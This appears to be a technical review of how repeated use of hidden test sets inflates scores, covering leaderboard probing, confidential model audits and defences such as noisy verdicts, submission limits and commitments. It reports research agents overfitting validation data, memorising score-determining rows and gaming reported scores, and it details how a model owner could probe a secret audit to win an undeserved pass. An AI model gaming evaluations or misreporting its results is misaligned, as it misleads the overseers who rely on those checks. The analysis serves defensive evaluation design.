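One explanation is that models resemble each other. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* found that image classifiers largely agree in their predictions, so chance tends to raise or lower their scores together. Suppose two models, each with a true accuracy of 75%, are tested on 10,000 items. If their errors are independent, exactly one of them is right on about 37.5% of the items, and chance typically separates their scores by 0.6 points. If exactly one is right on only 15%, chance typically separates them by 0.4 points. Picking the higher scorer then does about as much harm as it would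 if the errors were independent and the test were two and a half times larger. An attacker can avoid this protection by submitting random lists of answers, which agree only by chance.

Another explanation is the number of classes. Feldman and colleagues proved a limit for tests with many classes that also applies to attackers, unless they see a more revealing metric than accuracy or start from a good model, as in the ImageNet attack. The number of classes cannot explain the Kaggle results, because 40 of the 120 contests used AUC, normally a metric for yes/no labels, and their results were similar overall.

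Blum and Hardt suggested another explanation, that researchers in effect run the Ladder themselves by responding only to clear improvements. Recht and colleagues found little evidence for or against this. Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026) tested a related idea in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, using research agents, which are language models that write and run code to train better models. The agents worked on eight tasks, from census predictions to image generation. The agents could submit each model for scoring on a hidden validation set, and Bertran, Roth and Wu kept another set untouched for checking.

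Agents saw the numerical score in one condition and learned only whether the new model beat the best so far in the other. They did as well or slightly better on the untouched data in all eight tasks with only the yes/no feedback, so they did not need the exact scores. But an attacker can use the exact scores, and can recover labels one at a time even from yes/no answers.

Bertran and colleagues offer the broader explanation that good models are easy to describe. After one agent found a good model, a second agent summarised the method in at most 32 tokens (words or pieces of words), listing choices such as the model's size and the training procedure. A fresh agent then got the summary and the training data, but not the hidden set, the code or the scores. In 38 of 41 cases, its model matched the original to within 5% or did better. A short summary has little room for information about individual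 test items, so most of the improvement must come from methods that work in general.

This rests on the same kind of counting argument as the Ladder, which gives only a loose guarantee. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, a 32-token summary and 5,000 test items, the error could still be as large as about 20 points. The practical evidence is stronger than the theorem, but neither covers an attacker, because the list of recovered labels would not fit into a short summary.

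### Research agents that did overfit

Agents can run hundreds of experiments without a break, so they might overfit more than people do. In the main experiment by Bertran and colleagues, scores on the hidden and untouched data stayed close together throughout. The researchers then gave agents the validation examples themselves and told them to maximise the score at all costs. In 38 of 102 checkpoints, the validation result was more than 10% better than the result on untouched data. Fresh agents working from 128-token summaries reproduced none of those 38 results and failed on 6 of the other 64, so failure to reproduce a result is a useful warning sign of overfitting. The agents that overfit were deliberately exploiting examples they could see, so the experiment does not show that they could have done the same from scores alone.

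In *cua-speedrun* (2026), an agent overfitted badly without being told to cheat. It had to choose 32 of 107 computer tasks so that a model's results on them would predict its score on all 107. The agent had results from six models and saw its average prediction error after each attempt. Over 34 candidate methods, the error fell from 2.43 points to 0.01. On a seventh model, whose results the researchers had withheld, the error rose from 3.90 to 4.00. One withheld model is weak evidence about the size of the effect, but the contrast with Bertran and colleagues makes sense because their validation sets had thousands of items, while this one had six models.

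The choice of agent also matters. *Autoresearch with Coding Agents* (2026) describes two agents that tried to improve a score on data from Quran recitations. One kept to general rules even when that lowered its score, while the other memorised the rows that determined it. The memorising stopped once the instructions included one paragraph about a held-out split.

Larger estimates should be interpreted with care. *AIRA_2* (2026) cites experiments on MLE-bench, in which agents enter machine-learning contests. If the agents had chosen their final submissions by test score instead of validation score, the share of medals would have risen by 9 to 13 percentage points. Part of that rise would be luck, because choosing by test score itself overfits to the test. *AIRA_2* also attributes the gap to agents that game the scores they report, and warns that bugs can inflate validation results.

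*OWE-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of long engineering projects, separates these causes by comparing agents with reference designs. On a task about concrete buildings, the agents' reward fell by 0.107 more between practice and hidden cases than that of the best-known designs (95% confidence interval 0.019 to 0.187). About half of this excess was associated with building size, which counts for more in the hidden cases. Overfitting might explain the remaining 0.05 or so.

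### Ten thousand scores on 100 puzzles

Nobody has measured how much the roughly 10,000 scores reported on ARC-AGI-1's hidden tasks inflated later results. *ARC Prize 2024* calls the risk of overfitting "significant" and notes that the 100 tasks had not changed since 2019. Comparing scores on the hidden and public tasks would not isolate the inflation. Chollet and colleagues report that the public tasks were generally easier, so a lower score on the hidden tasks could simply reflect their difficulty.

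On a test this small, picking the best of many entries can inflate the top score even if nobody tries to learn anything about the test's contents. If 10,000 unrelated programs each had a 30% chance of solving each task, the average program would solve 30 of the 100 tasks, but the best would solve about 48 by luck. Real entrants borrow heavily from each other's programs, which makes the effect smaller.

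ARC-AGI-2 has 120 semi-private tasks for the leaderboard and 120 private ones for the final ranking. According to *ARC Prize 2025*, the organisers report the best results only on these two sets and evened out the tasks' difficulty. Increasing the number of tasks from 100 to 120 hardly helps, since it reduces the standard error of a 50% score from 5.0 points to 4.6. The protection comes from keeping the final tasks out of the leaderboard, as Kaggle does.

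*Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (2026) reports that its system scored 76.1% on the 120 public ARC-AGI-2 tasks used to tune it and 72.9% on the semi-private tasks. The paper presents the small gap as a sign of limited overfitting. But with so few tasks, two such scores would typically differ by more than 5 points by chance alone, so the comparison can't show whether the system overfit moderately or not at all.

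### Baidu's extra submissions

The organisers of the annual ImageNet challenge allowed two submissions a week to their test server. In June 2015, they announced that a team from Baidu, a Chinese technology company, had evaded the limit. According to ImageNet (2015), the team used at least 30 accounts to make at least 200 submissions between 28 November 2014 and 13 May 2015, including more than 40 in five days. The limit would have allowed about 48 over the whole period.

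The Register (2015) reports that Baidu had claimed a record error rate of 4.58%, lower than Google's 4.8% and Microsoft's 4.94%. *Rule breach gets Baidu team sidelined in AI contest* (2015) reports that the organisers said the extra submissions had given the team a potentially significant advantage. Baidu apologised in a note added to its research paper. Netimperative reports that the company lost its win and was banned from similar challenges for a year.

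The team's gain depends on how it used the scores. On a test of 100,000 images, an error rate near 4.6% has a standard error of about 0.07 points. The best of 200 equally good, independent models would look about 0.18 points better than it was, close to Baidu's lead of 0.22 points over Google. But the best of 48 would look about 0.15 points better, so choosing from 200 models instead of 48 would have added only about 0.03 points. The submissions could have helped more if the team used them to decide which methods to develop, a possibility that Netimperative mentions.

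The team broke the limit deliberately. The organisers' statement was about the number of accounts and submissions, and they did not say that the team tried to reconstruct labels. The case is best understood as a serious breach of the rules with an unknown effect on the score.

### Picking the best of many private variants

Selective reporting can inflate a ranking even without a fixed test set. Chatbot Arena ranks language models by the votes of people who compare two answers. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) found that a few companies could test several variants privately and publish only the best. One company tested 27 variants before a release. In a simulation, testing 20 variants raised the highest score by about 50 points. On the usual scale for such ratings, a 50-point lead means winning about 57% of comparisons.

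In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, LMArena rejects a claim that testing before release could add more than 100 points, saying that the plotted numbers behind it did not come from Chatbot Arena. It also says that open models made up 40.9% of the leaderboard, while the paper had counted 8.8%. In a statement reported by The Decoder, LMArena defended private testing as a legitimate way to find out which variant people prefer.

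That defence is sound when the variants really differ. If people prefer one, the company should release it, and its higher score is deserved. But luck can also raise the top score. If 20 variants are equally good and their scores vary independently, the highest is on average 1.9 standard errors too high. For luck alone to add 50 points, each score would need a standard error of about 27 points. Collecting more votes per variant would reduce the standard error, and with it the effect of luck. Private testing would still give an unfair advantage over companies that did not know they could do it.

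For benchmarks with fixed questions, Yang and Chen calculate how many hidden variants a published lead can withstand. They assume that no variant is truly better than the competitor, and ask how often the best of k would still lead by the observed margin m. Luck inflates the lead most when all the variants are exactly as good as the competitor. The scores are scaled to have a standard deviation of 1, and in that case the probability is the average over G of

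1 − Φ((m − G)/√(1 − ρ))^k.

G is the luck common to all the variants' leads, and ρ is the correlation between the variants' scores. For a given G, the term with the power k is the chance that none of the k variants exceeds the margin. Yang and Chen then look for the largest k that keeps the probability at or below 5%.

On the first version of the Open LLM Leaderboard, the top model led by 2.61 standard errors, one of the few leads with statistical support. The lead keeps that support with 17 hidden variants if the variants' scores have a correlation of at least 0.56. With 27 variants, the correlation must be at least 0.69, or 0.85 if the calculation allows for errors in its other inputs. On the second version, the fourth-ranked model's lead of 3.01 standard errors kept its statistical support with 27 variants under every correction in the main comparison. The number 27 comes from Chatbot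 Arena, and nobody has shown that anyone tested as many variants for the Open LLM Leaderboard.

The correlation is hard to estimate. Among five variants that Yang and Chen trained, it was about 0.90 for individual answers but only 0.46 for the combined score. The combined score's correlation was lower because a short mathematics test, on which the variants agreed less, caused 91% of that score's random variation. It rose to 0.92 when Yang and Chen treated whole subjects in the larger test, rather than single questions, as the random sample.

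Yang and Chen suggest that leaderboards ask developers how many variants they tested and ask for a record showing that they fixed the list of variants before seeing any benchmark results. The calculation assumes that they did.

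## What could a model owner learn from repeated confidential audits?

In a confidential audit, the model owner keeps the weights secret and the auditor keeps the test secret. Here the test is 2,000 yes/no items with their labels. The two parties first agree on the model's architecture and on what the protocol will reveal. Then the owner enters the weights and the auditor enters the test. The protocol runs the model on every item and counts the answers that match the labels, all on encrypted or secret-shared numbers. It reveals only the agreed output, such as "1,700 correct" or "pass".

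Cryptographers prove such a protocol secure by showing that anyone who knows one party's input and output could convincingly imitate all the messages that party received. The party therefore learns nothing from the messages that it couldn't work out from its own input and output. But the guarantee doesn't limit what the party can learn from the output itself, so after twelve audits the owner can learn from twelve models and their scores, as a leaderboard participant can.

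The owner to worry about follows the protocol and cannot break the encryption. They never see a test item or the result for a single item, but they can submit any weights, compare their models on their own data, and swap results with other owners. They may want a pass they don't deserve, or to work out which items in a pool of likely candidates are in the test set.

### Why the auditor can't spot a probe

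The operator of an ordinary leaderboard can inspect submissions and easily spot a list of random answers, or one that changes a single answer from the day before. In a confidential audit, the auditor sees the model's weights only as random-looking numbers, so they cannot tell from the weights whether the model was retrained or built to probe the test.

The public architecture gives the auditor limited evidence. A submission that runs two complete models and picks between their answers is twice as large as either, which may make the auditor suspicious. But many current models already consist of several "expert" parts, with a router that decides which experts handle each input. Protocols such as SecMoE keep all the weights secret, including the router's, so an owner could use the router to hide an arbitrary rule for choosing between two experts. The owner could also train one ordinary model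 to imitate the combination.

The scores don't reveal that the owner is probing the test set either. Variants of a good model made for probing score about as well as the model itself, so their results look like those of a team making small changes that mostly don't help.

### A series of audits

Suppose an owner has two models, A and B, that each get 1,700 of the 2,000 items right, or 85%. They give different answers on 400 items, and each is right on 200 of those. The owner doesn't know which items these are and doesn't need to know.

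The first two audits score A and B. For each of the next twelve, the owner submits a random mix, choosing A's or B's answer at random for each input. A mix gets 1,700 items right on average, with a standard deviation of 10. The owner then uses the twelve scores for a boosting attack on the 400 disputed items. The attack's majority vote is right on about 222 of them instead of 200, for an expected score of 1,722, or 86.1%.

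| Random mixes audited | Gain from majority vote | Gain from weighted vote | Gain on fresh data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 1.1 points | 1.4 points | 0 |
| 40 | 2.0 points | 2.5 points | 0 |
| 100 | 3.1 points | 3.8 points | 0 |

The last column is zero because A and B are also equally accurate on new items, so no random mix of the two is more accurate than either. *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* used the same construction, with thousands of mixes, to attack language-model benchmarks.

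After twelve mixes the harm is modest. The random choice of 2,000 test items already gives the score a standard error of 0.8 points, and the owner has gained somewhat more than that. The gain could still decide a borderline case. About 40 mixes would raise the expected score to a pass mark of 87%.

Whether announcing only pass or fail prevents this depends on the pass mark. The majority vote uses only whether each mix scored above or below 85%. If the pass mark is 85%, the verdicts reveal exactly that, and the owner gains the same 1.1 points. If it is 87%, it lies four standard deviations above the mixes' average score, so practically every mix fails and the owner learns almost nothing from the verdicts.

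An owner whose models score well above the pass mark can lower their scores by adding wrong answers on a fixed random share of inputs until about half the variants pass. From then on, each verdict is informative. The owner doesn't need help to pass, but could use a strong, expensive model to find out which candidate items are in the test and then train a cheaper model on them.

### Worst-case gaps

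The vote is only one attack. The counting argument behind the Ladder mechanism gives a limit for all of them. If the owner's strategy could lead to N different models in all, and the test has n items, then with 95% confidence no audited model scores above its true accuracy by more than

√(ln(N/0.05)/(2n)).

With exact scores on 2,000 items, each audit has 2,001 possible results. The twelfth model can depend on the eleven earlier results, so N, the number of different models the owner might submit, is about 2 × 10³⁶. With pass or fail results, there is one possible first model, two possible second models, four possible third models and so on, which makes N 4,095. If the audits also end at the first pass, an owner who is still submitting has seen only failures and could have chosen all twelve models in advance, so N is 12.

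| What the owner learns | Largest gap, 12 audits | Largest gap, 100 audits |
|---|---|---|
| Exact score | 15 points | 43 points |
| Pass or fail | 5.3 points | 13 points |
| Pass or fail, ending at the first pass | 3.7 points | 4.4 points |

For a single model fixed in advance, the same formula gives 2.7 points. Reporting verdicts instead of exact scores therefore removes most of the uncertainty above that level, and stopping the audits at the first passing verdict removes most of the rest.

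The 15-point figure is probably far too pessimistic. Even for coin flips on 2,000 yes/no items, where there is most to gain, a weighted vote over eleven random lists adds only about 3 points on average. No one has shown that an owner could get close to 15. But an auditor has to use the table if they want a guarantee that doesn't depend on the owner's ingenuity.

Ending the series at the first pass is a problem for a company that updates its model every few months and needs a new verdict each time. The auditor can relax the rule without losing much. If the series of twelve ends at the second pass instead, N rises from 12 to 78 and the gap from 3.7 to 4.3 points. The amount leaked depends on how often the verdict differs from the usual one. When nearly every model gets the same verdict, whether pass or fail, that verdict reveals little about the test.

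### Buchsbaum's noisy verdicts

Buchsbaum and colleagues, who pointed out this leak in 2018, also proposed a remedy. Their Threshold algorithm counts how many of the n tests a model passes, adds two random numbers drawn from Laplace distributions, and returns "pass" if the total is above the pass mark. (As printed, the algorithm compares the count with ρ, a fraction between 0 and 1, but the comparison only makes sense with n times ρ.) The noise makes the verdicts differentially private, which lets them prove that n tests can be used to audit on the order of n² models, ignoring logarithmic factors, even if each model depends on earlier verdicts.

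The theorem has two settings, α and β. With probability at least 1 − 2β, the algorithm passes every model whose true score is at least 2α above the pass mark and fails every model at least 2α below it. The theorem does not cover models in between. With both settings at 0.05, a fairly loose standard, the verdicts are correct with at least 90% probability for models at least 10 points from the mark.

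The theorem then sets the privacy parameter ε to α/13, or 1/260. Solving its equation for δ gives about 4 × 10⁻¹⁹, and the formula for the number of tests gives n = 6.0 million. Even that is not enough for many models. The proof also requires

αn ≥ (ln k + ln(2k/β))·√(512·k·ln(1/δ))/ε,

where k is the number of models. For 6 million tests this holds when k is 2 and fails when k is 3. To judge 1,000 models, the auditor would need about 420 million tests.

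An auditor who adds no noise can guarantee the same standard with far fewer items. By the counting argument, exact verdicts on two adaptively chosen models need 170 items, and 1,000 models need about 35,000. As with noisy scores, adding noise eventually reduces the number of items needed, but with the constants in this proof, only after more than a trillion audits. Buchsbaum and colleagues were right about the leak and how the protection scales, but nobody could use their theorem to choose the size of a real test.

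Buchsbaum and colleagues also ran an experiment to find out whether secure testing is fast enough. Three servers applied a lending model made up of 32 small decision trees to customer data with 48 attributes, without revealing either the model or the data. This took 15.4 seconds, including 13.5 seconds of exchanging messages. The protocol stays secure even if one of the three servers cheats. The experiment didn't include the noisy verdict, which they expect to add no noticeable time. That is plausible, since drawing two random numbers is little work compared with running a model. Nobody in the experiment submitted a series of models and tried to learn from the answers, so it doesn't show how much information repeated audits would leak.

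### Who hears the result, and when

The simplest defence is to withhold the score from the owner. In secure inference, the output normally goes to the party that supplied the data, here the auditor, so the owner learns the score only if the auditor shares it. A regulator that monitors models for its own information could keep every result private and reuse the test freely. But most audits are done to make a decision. If a company must pass before it can sell its product, it learns the verdict when it is allowed to sell.

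Keeping the audit method confidential also helps. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that owners who know the precise methods or metrics may raise their score on the narrow set of test cases without improving the property the evaluator cares about. This applies even if owners never see the items. A score is also harder to interpret without knowing how the auditor weights the items.

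Delaying the release of scores is often easier than withholding them. If the auditor tests twelve models and announces all the scores on the same day, no model can depend on any of the scores. The largest gap is then 3.7 points even with exact scores, the same as when the auditor gives verdicts and stops at the first pass. Buchsbaum and colleagues point to American college admissions, where all the candidates for one sitting of the SAT take it at the same time. In 2017, 1.8 million students took the test, which had seven versions. The drawback is that an owner who has just fixed a dangerous fault may have to keep the old model in service until the next test date.

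### Noise that neither side controls

If the auditor does announce results one by one, noise makes each less informative. In the example, the scores of random mixes have a standard deviation of half a point. With twelve mixes, noise with a standard deviation of one point cuts the owner's gain from 1.1 points to about 0.5, and the owner needs five times as many audits to get back to 1.1.

The protocol itself has to generate the noise, because an owner who chose it could subtract it, and an auditor who chose it could fail a model on purpose. Both parties can enter random bits, which the protocol combines so that the result is random as long as either party chose its bits at random. This works only if the protocol detects cheating. In a protocol that doesn't, such as SecMoE, a party that ignores the instructions might be able to influence the noise.

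An owner could have the same model audited ten times and average the scores to reduce the noise. The protocol can block this by always returning the same score for an identical model, but changing the last digit of one weight is enough for the model to count as new. Noise therefore slows the owner down, but the number of audits still needs to be limited.

Adding noise to scores also hurts honest owners. A model whose true accuracy is one point above the pass mark will fail a 2,000-item test about 11% of the time because of bad luck in the choice of items. With one point of added noise, that rises to about 22%. An owner whose model fails this way will want another try, which uses up more of the test.

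### One budget for the whole test

Any limit on audits has to apply to the test set as a whole, not to each owner separately. Suppose 50 companies are each allowed twelve audits. If they all submit mixes of the same models A and B and share their results, they have scores for 600 mixes, and the gain rises from 1.1 points to 6.7. The counting argument's upper limit on the gap rises from 5.3 points for twelve pass/fail verdicts to 32 for 600. Results can also be combined without a conspiracy, since a parent company may own several of the companies, or one supplier may build models for them all.

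*STAR* (Servan-Schreiber, Kraska and colleagues, 2019) describes a system for scientific data in which all researchers share one budget. The data owner releases part of a dataset openly and the rest in encrypted form. Researchers can compute a statistical test on the encrypted part, but the result is encrypted too. Several servers each hold a piece of the key and must work together to decrypt the result, which they then write to a public log. Nobody can run twenty tests and report only the best one, because all twenty are in the log.

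STAR then applies a rule called α-investing, which uses a budget for false discoveries to set the p-value threshold for each hypothesis. With the settings in the paper's example, the budget starts at 0.05 and the first hypothesis needs a p-value of 0.036 or less. Each failure removes three quarters of the remaining budget, so the threshold falls to 0.009 after one failure and 0.002 after two. A success adds 0.0125 to the budget.

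The log would suit model audits well, since it shows exactly how often anyone has used a test set. The budget rule is less suitable because the boosting attack violates one of its assumptions. The rule corrects for the number of tests, but it assumes that information from earlier results doesn't make a false hypothesis more likely to succeed. Servan-Schreiber and colleagues acknowledge that researchers might be able to reconstruct the data from enough exact results, and offer a version that reveals only whether each result is significant. Their guarantees also depend on the data owner not colluding with the researchers. In an audit, the corresponding risk is that the auditor leaks the test.

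The auditor can reserve part of the shared budget for each owner so that no owner can use it all and leave rivals without an audit. But the auditor then has to calculate the risk for all the reserved parts together.

### What a committed model adds

An owner can commit to a model by publishing a hash of its weights, a short string that reveals nothing useful about the weights but would change if they did. The auditor can then check that the model the owner later uses is the one that was audited. In *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models*, Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues (2024) present ZKAudit, a protocol that also lets the owner prove that it obtained the committed weights by training on a committed dataset, without revealing the weights or the data. For small models, they put the cost of an audit at as little as $10 for a recommender system and $108 for an image classifier.

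A proof of training rules out hand-assembled weights, such as a router with a built-in random rule, but it doesn't rule out probing. The owner chooses the training data, and Waiwitlikhit and colleagues list manipulated data among the things ZKAudit can't protect against. An owner could label a dataset with the answers of a random mix, train a model on it in the approved way and get a valid proof. The model would imitate the mix imperfectly, and each variant would require another training run. For a large model, the expense of those runs may well deter probing more than the cryptography does.

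ZKAudit also protects only the company's secrets. The auditor sends the company a function, and the company computes it and proves that it did so correctly. If that function contained test items, the company would see them. To hide the test as well, the auditor would have to combine the commitment with secure inference.

Commitments help most when an owner wants detailed results on several models at once. If the owner commits to all twelve before the first audit, the auditor can safely give exact scores for each, with the same limit of 3.7 points as on a common test day. An honest company can still choose among its finished candidates, but a prober can't submit the vote, the one submission that matters to them, because they can't write it until they have the scores.

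### Fresh items or one large set

Buchsbaum and colleagues also consider generating a new test for every model, which they describe as safe but expensive. For a pedestrian detector, for example, someone has to create and label every scene.

An auditor with 24,000 items who expects to run twelve audits can use 2,000 new items each time or all 24,000 every time. The counting argument gives the following largest gaps at 95% confidence.

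| Use of the items | Exact scores | Pass or fail |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 new items for each audit | 3.7 points | 3.7 points |
| All 24,000 items every time | 4.9 points | 1.5 points |

Fresh items are safer if owners get exact scores, but pooling the items is much better if they get only verdicts, because the larger sample improves accuracy by more than the verdicts reduce it. Using fresh items also means that an item leaked in some other way, such as through a careless employee, affects only one audit, a benefit these figures don't include.

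The auditor can also keep a final set in reserve, as Kaggle does with the private part of its test data. Owners use the ordinary test as often as the rules allow, and only models that pass it are tested on the final set. The first model to reach the final set is independent of its items, so a final set of 2,000 items is as accurate as a fresh test, with a largest gap of 2.7 points. But audits, unlike contests, have no closing day, and every verdict on the final set reveals a little about its items. If twelve models reach the final set and the auditor replaces it once one passes, the largest gap is again 3.7 points.

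### Results by group

An average score can hide poor performance for some people, so auditors often want separate results for groups of items, such as patients of different ages or questions on different subjects. These results reveal much more about the test set than one overall score does. Suppose the 2,000 items fall into ten groups of 200, with 40 disputed items in each. If the submitted model can recognise which group an input belongs to, the owner can run a separate vote in each group. Twelve mixes then gain a little over 3 points, about as much as 100 mixes with a single score.

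Reporting ten pass/fail results instead of one exact score on 2,000 items reduces the largest gap for twelve audits only from 15 points to 14, because the ten results still have 1,024 possible combinations, about half the number of possible exact scores. With exact scores for all ten groups, the largest gap is 38 points.

An auditor can keep most of the benefit by announcing one verdict that depends on all the groups, such as a pass only if the model reaches the mark in each. This verdict is still a single bit, and it discourages owners from ignoring any group, but an owner who fails doesn't learn which group to work on. The auditor can also supply a separate set of similar practice items, which owners can use to find weak groups and study as closely as they like.

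### Models that answer at random

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same model may get different scores in two audits. Suppose a model has an even chance of being right on each of 400 items and always gives the same answer on the rest. Its score then varies with a standard deviation of half a point, like the scores of the random mixes, and each run is in effect a new mix.

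A model's randomness does not protect the test from an owner who wants to probe it, because the owner can switch the randomness off. An owner with no interest in probing can have the same model audited repeatedly until it scores well. The best score from twelve runs is on average 0.8 points too high. If the owner supplies the random numbers, they can also reproduce each run afterwards and combine the runs by majority vote. The protocol should therefore draw these numbers itself, keep them secret, and average several runs of the model before announcing a result.

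### NIST's four-month rule

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has tested face recognition software on hidden images for many years. Developers submit a finished program, NIST runs it on its own computers, and the developers receive results without ever seeing the images. This puts them in the same position as a model owner in a confidential audit, although the test is not confidential in the cryptographic sense because NIST holds the program. In Route Fifty's *How NIST helps facial recognition make better matches* (2018), NIST's Patrick Grother calls such tests the gold standard because they reduce the opportunities to cheat.

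NIST keeps its test images hidden and also lets each developer submit only one program every four months. Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2019) explain in *Face Recognition Vendor Test Ongoing Frequently Asked Questions* that the limit slows developers' tuning to the test data and saves computing time. NIST's web page *Face Technology Evaluations* (2016), last updated in April 2025, still states the rule for the main tests, though NIST reserves the right to change it.

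At this pace, a developer needs three years and eight months to make twelve submissions and 33 years to make 100. By then, the program the developer wanted to promote would be long out of date. A large test also limits the gain. With a million yes/no comparisons and the same share of them in dispute, twelve random mixes would gain only 0.05 points, although even that may matter when error rates are tiny.

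Several other rules close routes that a submission limit leaves open.

- The program may not contact a server or use any device other than main memory. If NIST catches one trying, it stops all tests for that organisation and deletes its reports.
- The program may not adapt to the images it sees during the test.
- Developers have to sign an agreement, write from an organisation's e-mail address and have a real presence on the web, which makes it harder to open a second account.
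- Before the test, NIST checks that the program gives the same output on its computers as on the developer's. The images for this check needn't resemble those in the test.

NIST also requires developers to show high accuracy at the simpler task of comparing two faces before they can enter its test of searching for a face in a large collection (NIST, 2019). This preliminary test protects the main one by screening out weak or careless submissions.

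NIST does, however, publish its results, including error rates for particular population groups and types of image, so every developer sees everyone's scores. As the calculation for ten groups shows, this lets a prober learn more from each submission. The rest of the design depends on submissions being rare. NIST also runs each developer's two most recent programs on new datasets as it acquires them, and a program that scored well because it was tuned on the old images should do worse on the new ones.

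The burden on developers seems bearable, partly because they can practise elsewhere. Grother and colleagues do not share examples from the test, but they direct developers to public collections of similar photographs. A four-month wait would be harder on companies that update their models every few weeks.

### Audit protocols since 2025

Recent proposals mostly address leaks during the test. *Double Blind Evals* (2026) proposes sending the model's weights and the private test questions over encrypted connections into an enclave, a protected area of a computer that even its operator can't look into. It explains that if evaluators sent their questions to a company's public service instead, the company would receive them as plain text, and they might end up in later training data even if a contract forbade keeping them. An enclave can run much larger models than current cryptographic protocols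 can practically handle, but it requires trust in the hardware maker and doesn't stop a model owner from inferring the test's contents from the scores.

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes building a similar guarantee into AI chips, so that each side learns only the final result of an evaluation. It also suggests that such chips could prove that a developer ran certain evaluations at regular intervals during training. This would help track dangerous abilities as they develop, but it would produce many more results. A developer who sees a score at each of 100 checkpoints, and can adjust the training in between, has had 100 audits of one model. Sending the scores only to the auditor would avoid this problem.

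*Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, 2026) addresses a different form of cheating, in which a company gives the auditor better answers than it gives its customers. In a fairness audit of 400 people, half from each of two groups, changing two answers is enough to hide a difference of one percentage point. The paper's protocol makes the company answer a much larger set of questions and hides which of them the auditor will count. The company then has to falsify many more answers to get the same effect, and the auditor is more likely to catch it.

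Here the company sees every question, and the only secret is which ones count. Item identification works best in this situation because the auditor has supplied the list of candidates. If the company changed its answers to selected questions and saw the exact result each time, it could gradually find out which ones count. With 400 questions hidden among 4,000, it would need more than 200 results to be sure of finding them all, though far fewer to find some. The auditor can easily prevent this by choosing a new random 400 for each audit.

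In July 2026, NIST began extending its approach to general AI models by announcing the AI Technology Evaluation, in which some participants contribute unpublished datasets and others submit models for testing on them. The first three tasks concern quantum science, genomics and public safety. NIST presents the hidden data as protection against contamination, in which test items end up in training data. Model providers will also learn how they rank against others on the same data. According to NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE) FAQs*, each task has its own submission rules and NIST will post the scores. How long these datasets remain useful as hidden tests will depend largely on those rules.

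*LLM Olympiad* (2026) proposes a sealed exam to avoid reusing test sets. A small committee writes new tasks and publishes a hash of the encrypted file, so anyone can later check that nobody changed the tasks. Teams submit a frozen system before the tasks are opened. According to the proposal, a team may still try many variants in private and enter only the best. But if each team enters only one system, it has to choose that system using other data, so the choice can't overfit the sealed tasks.
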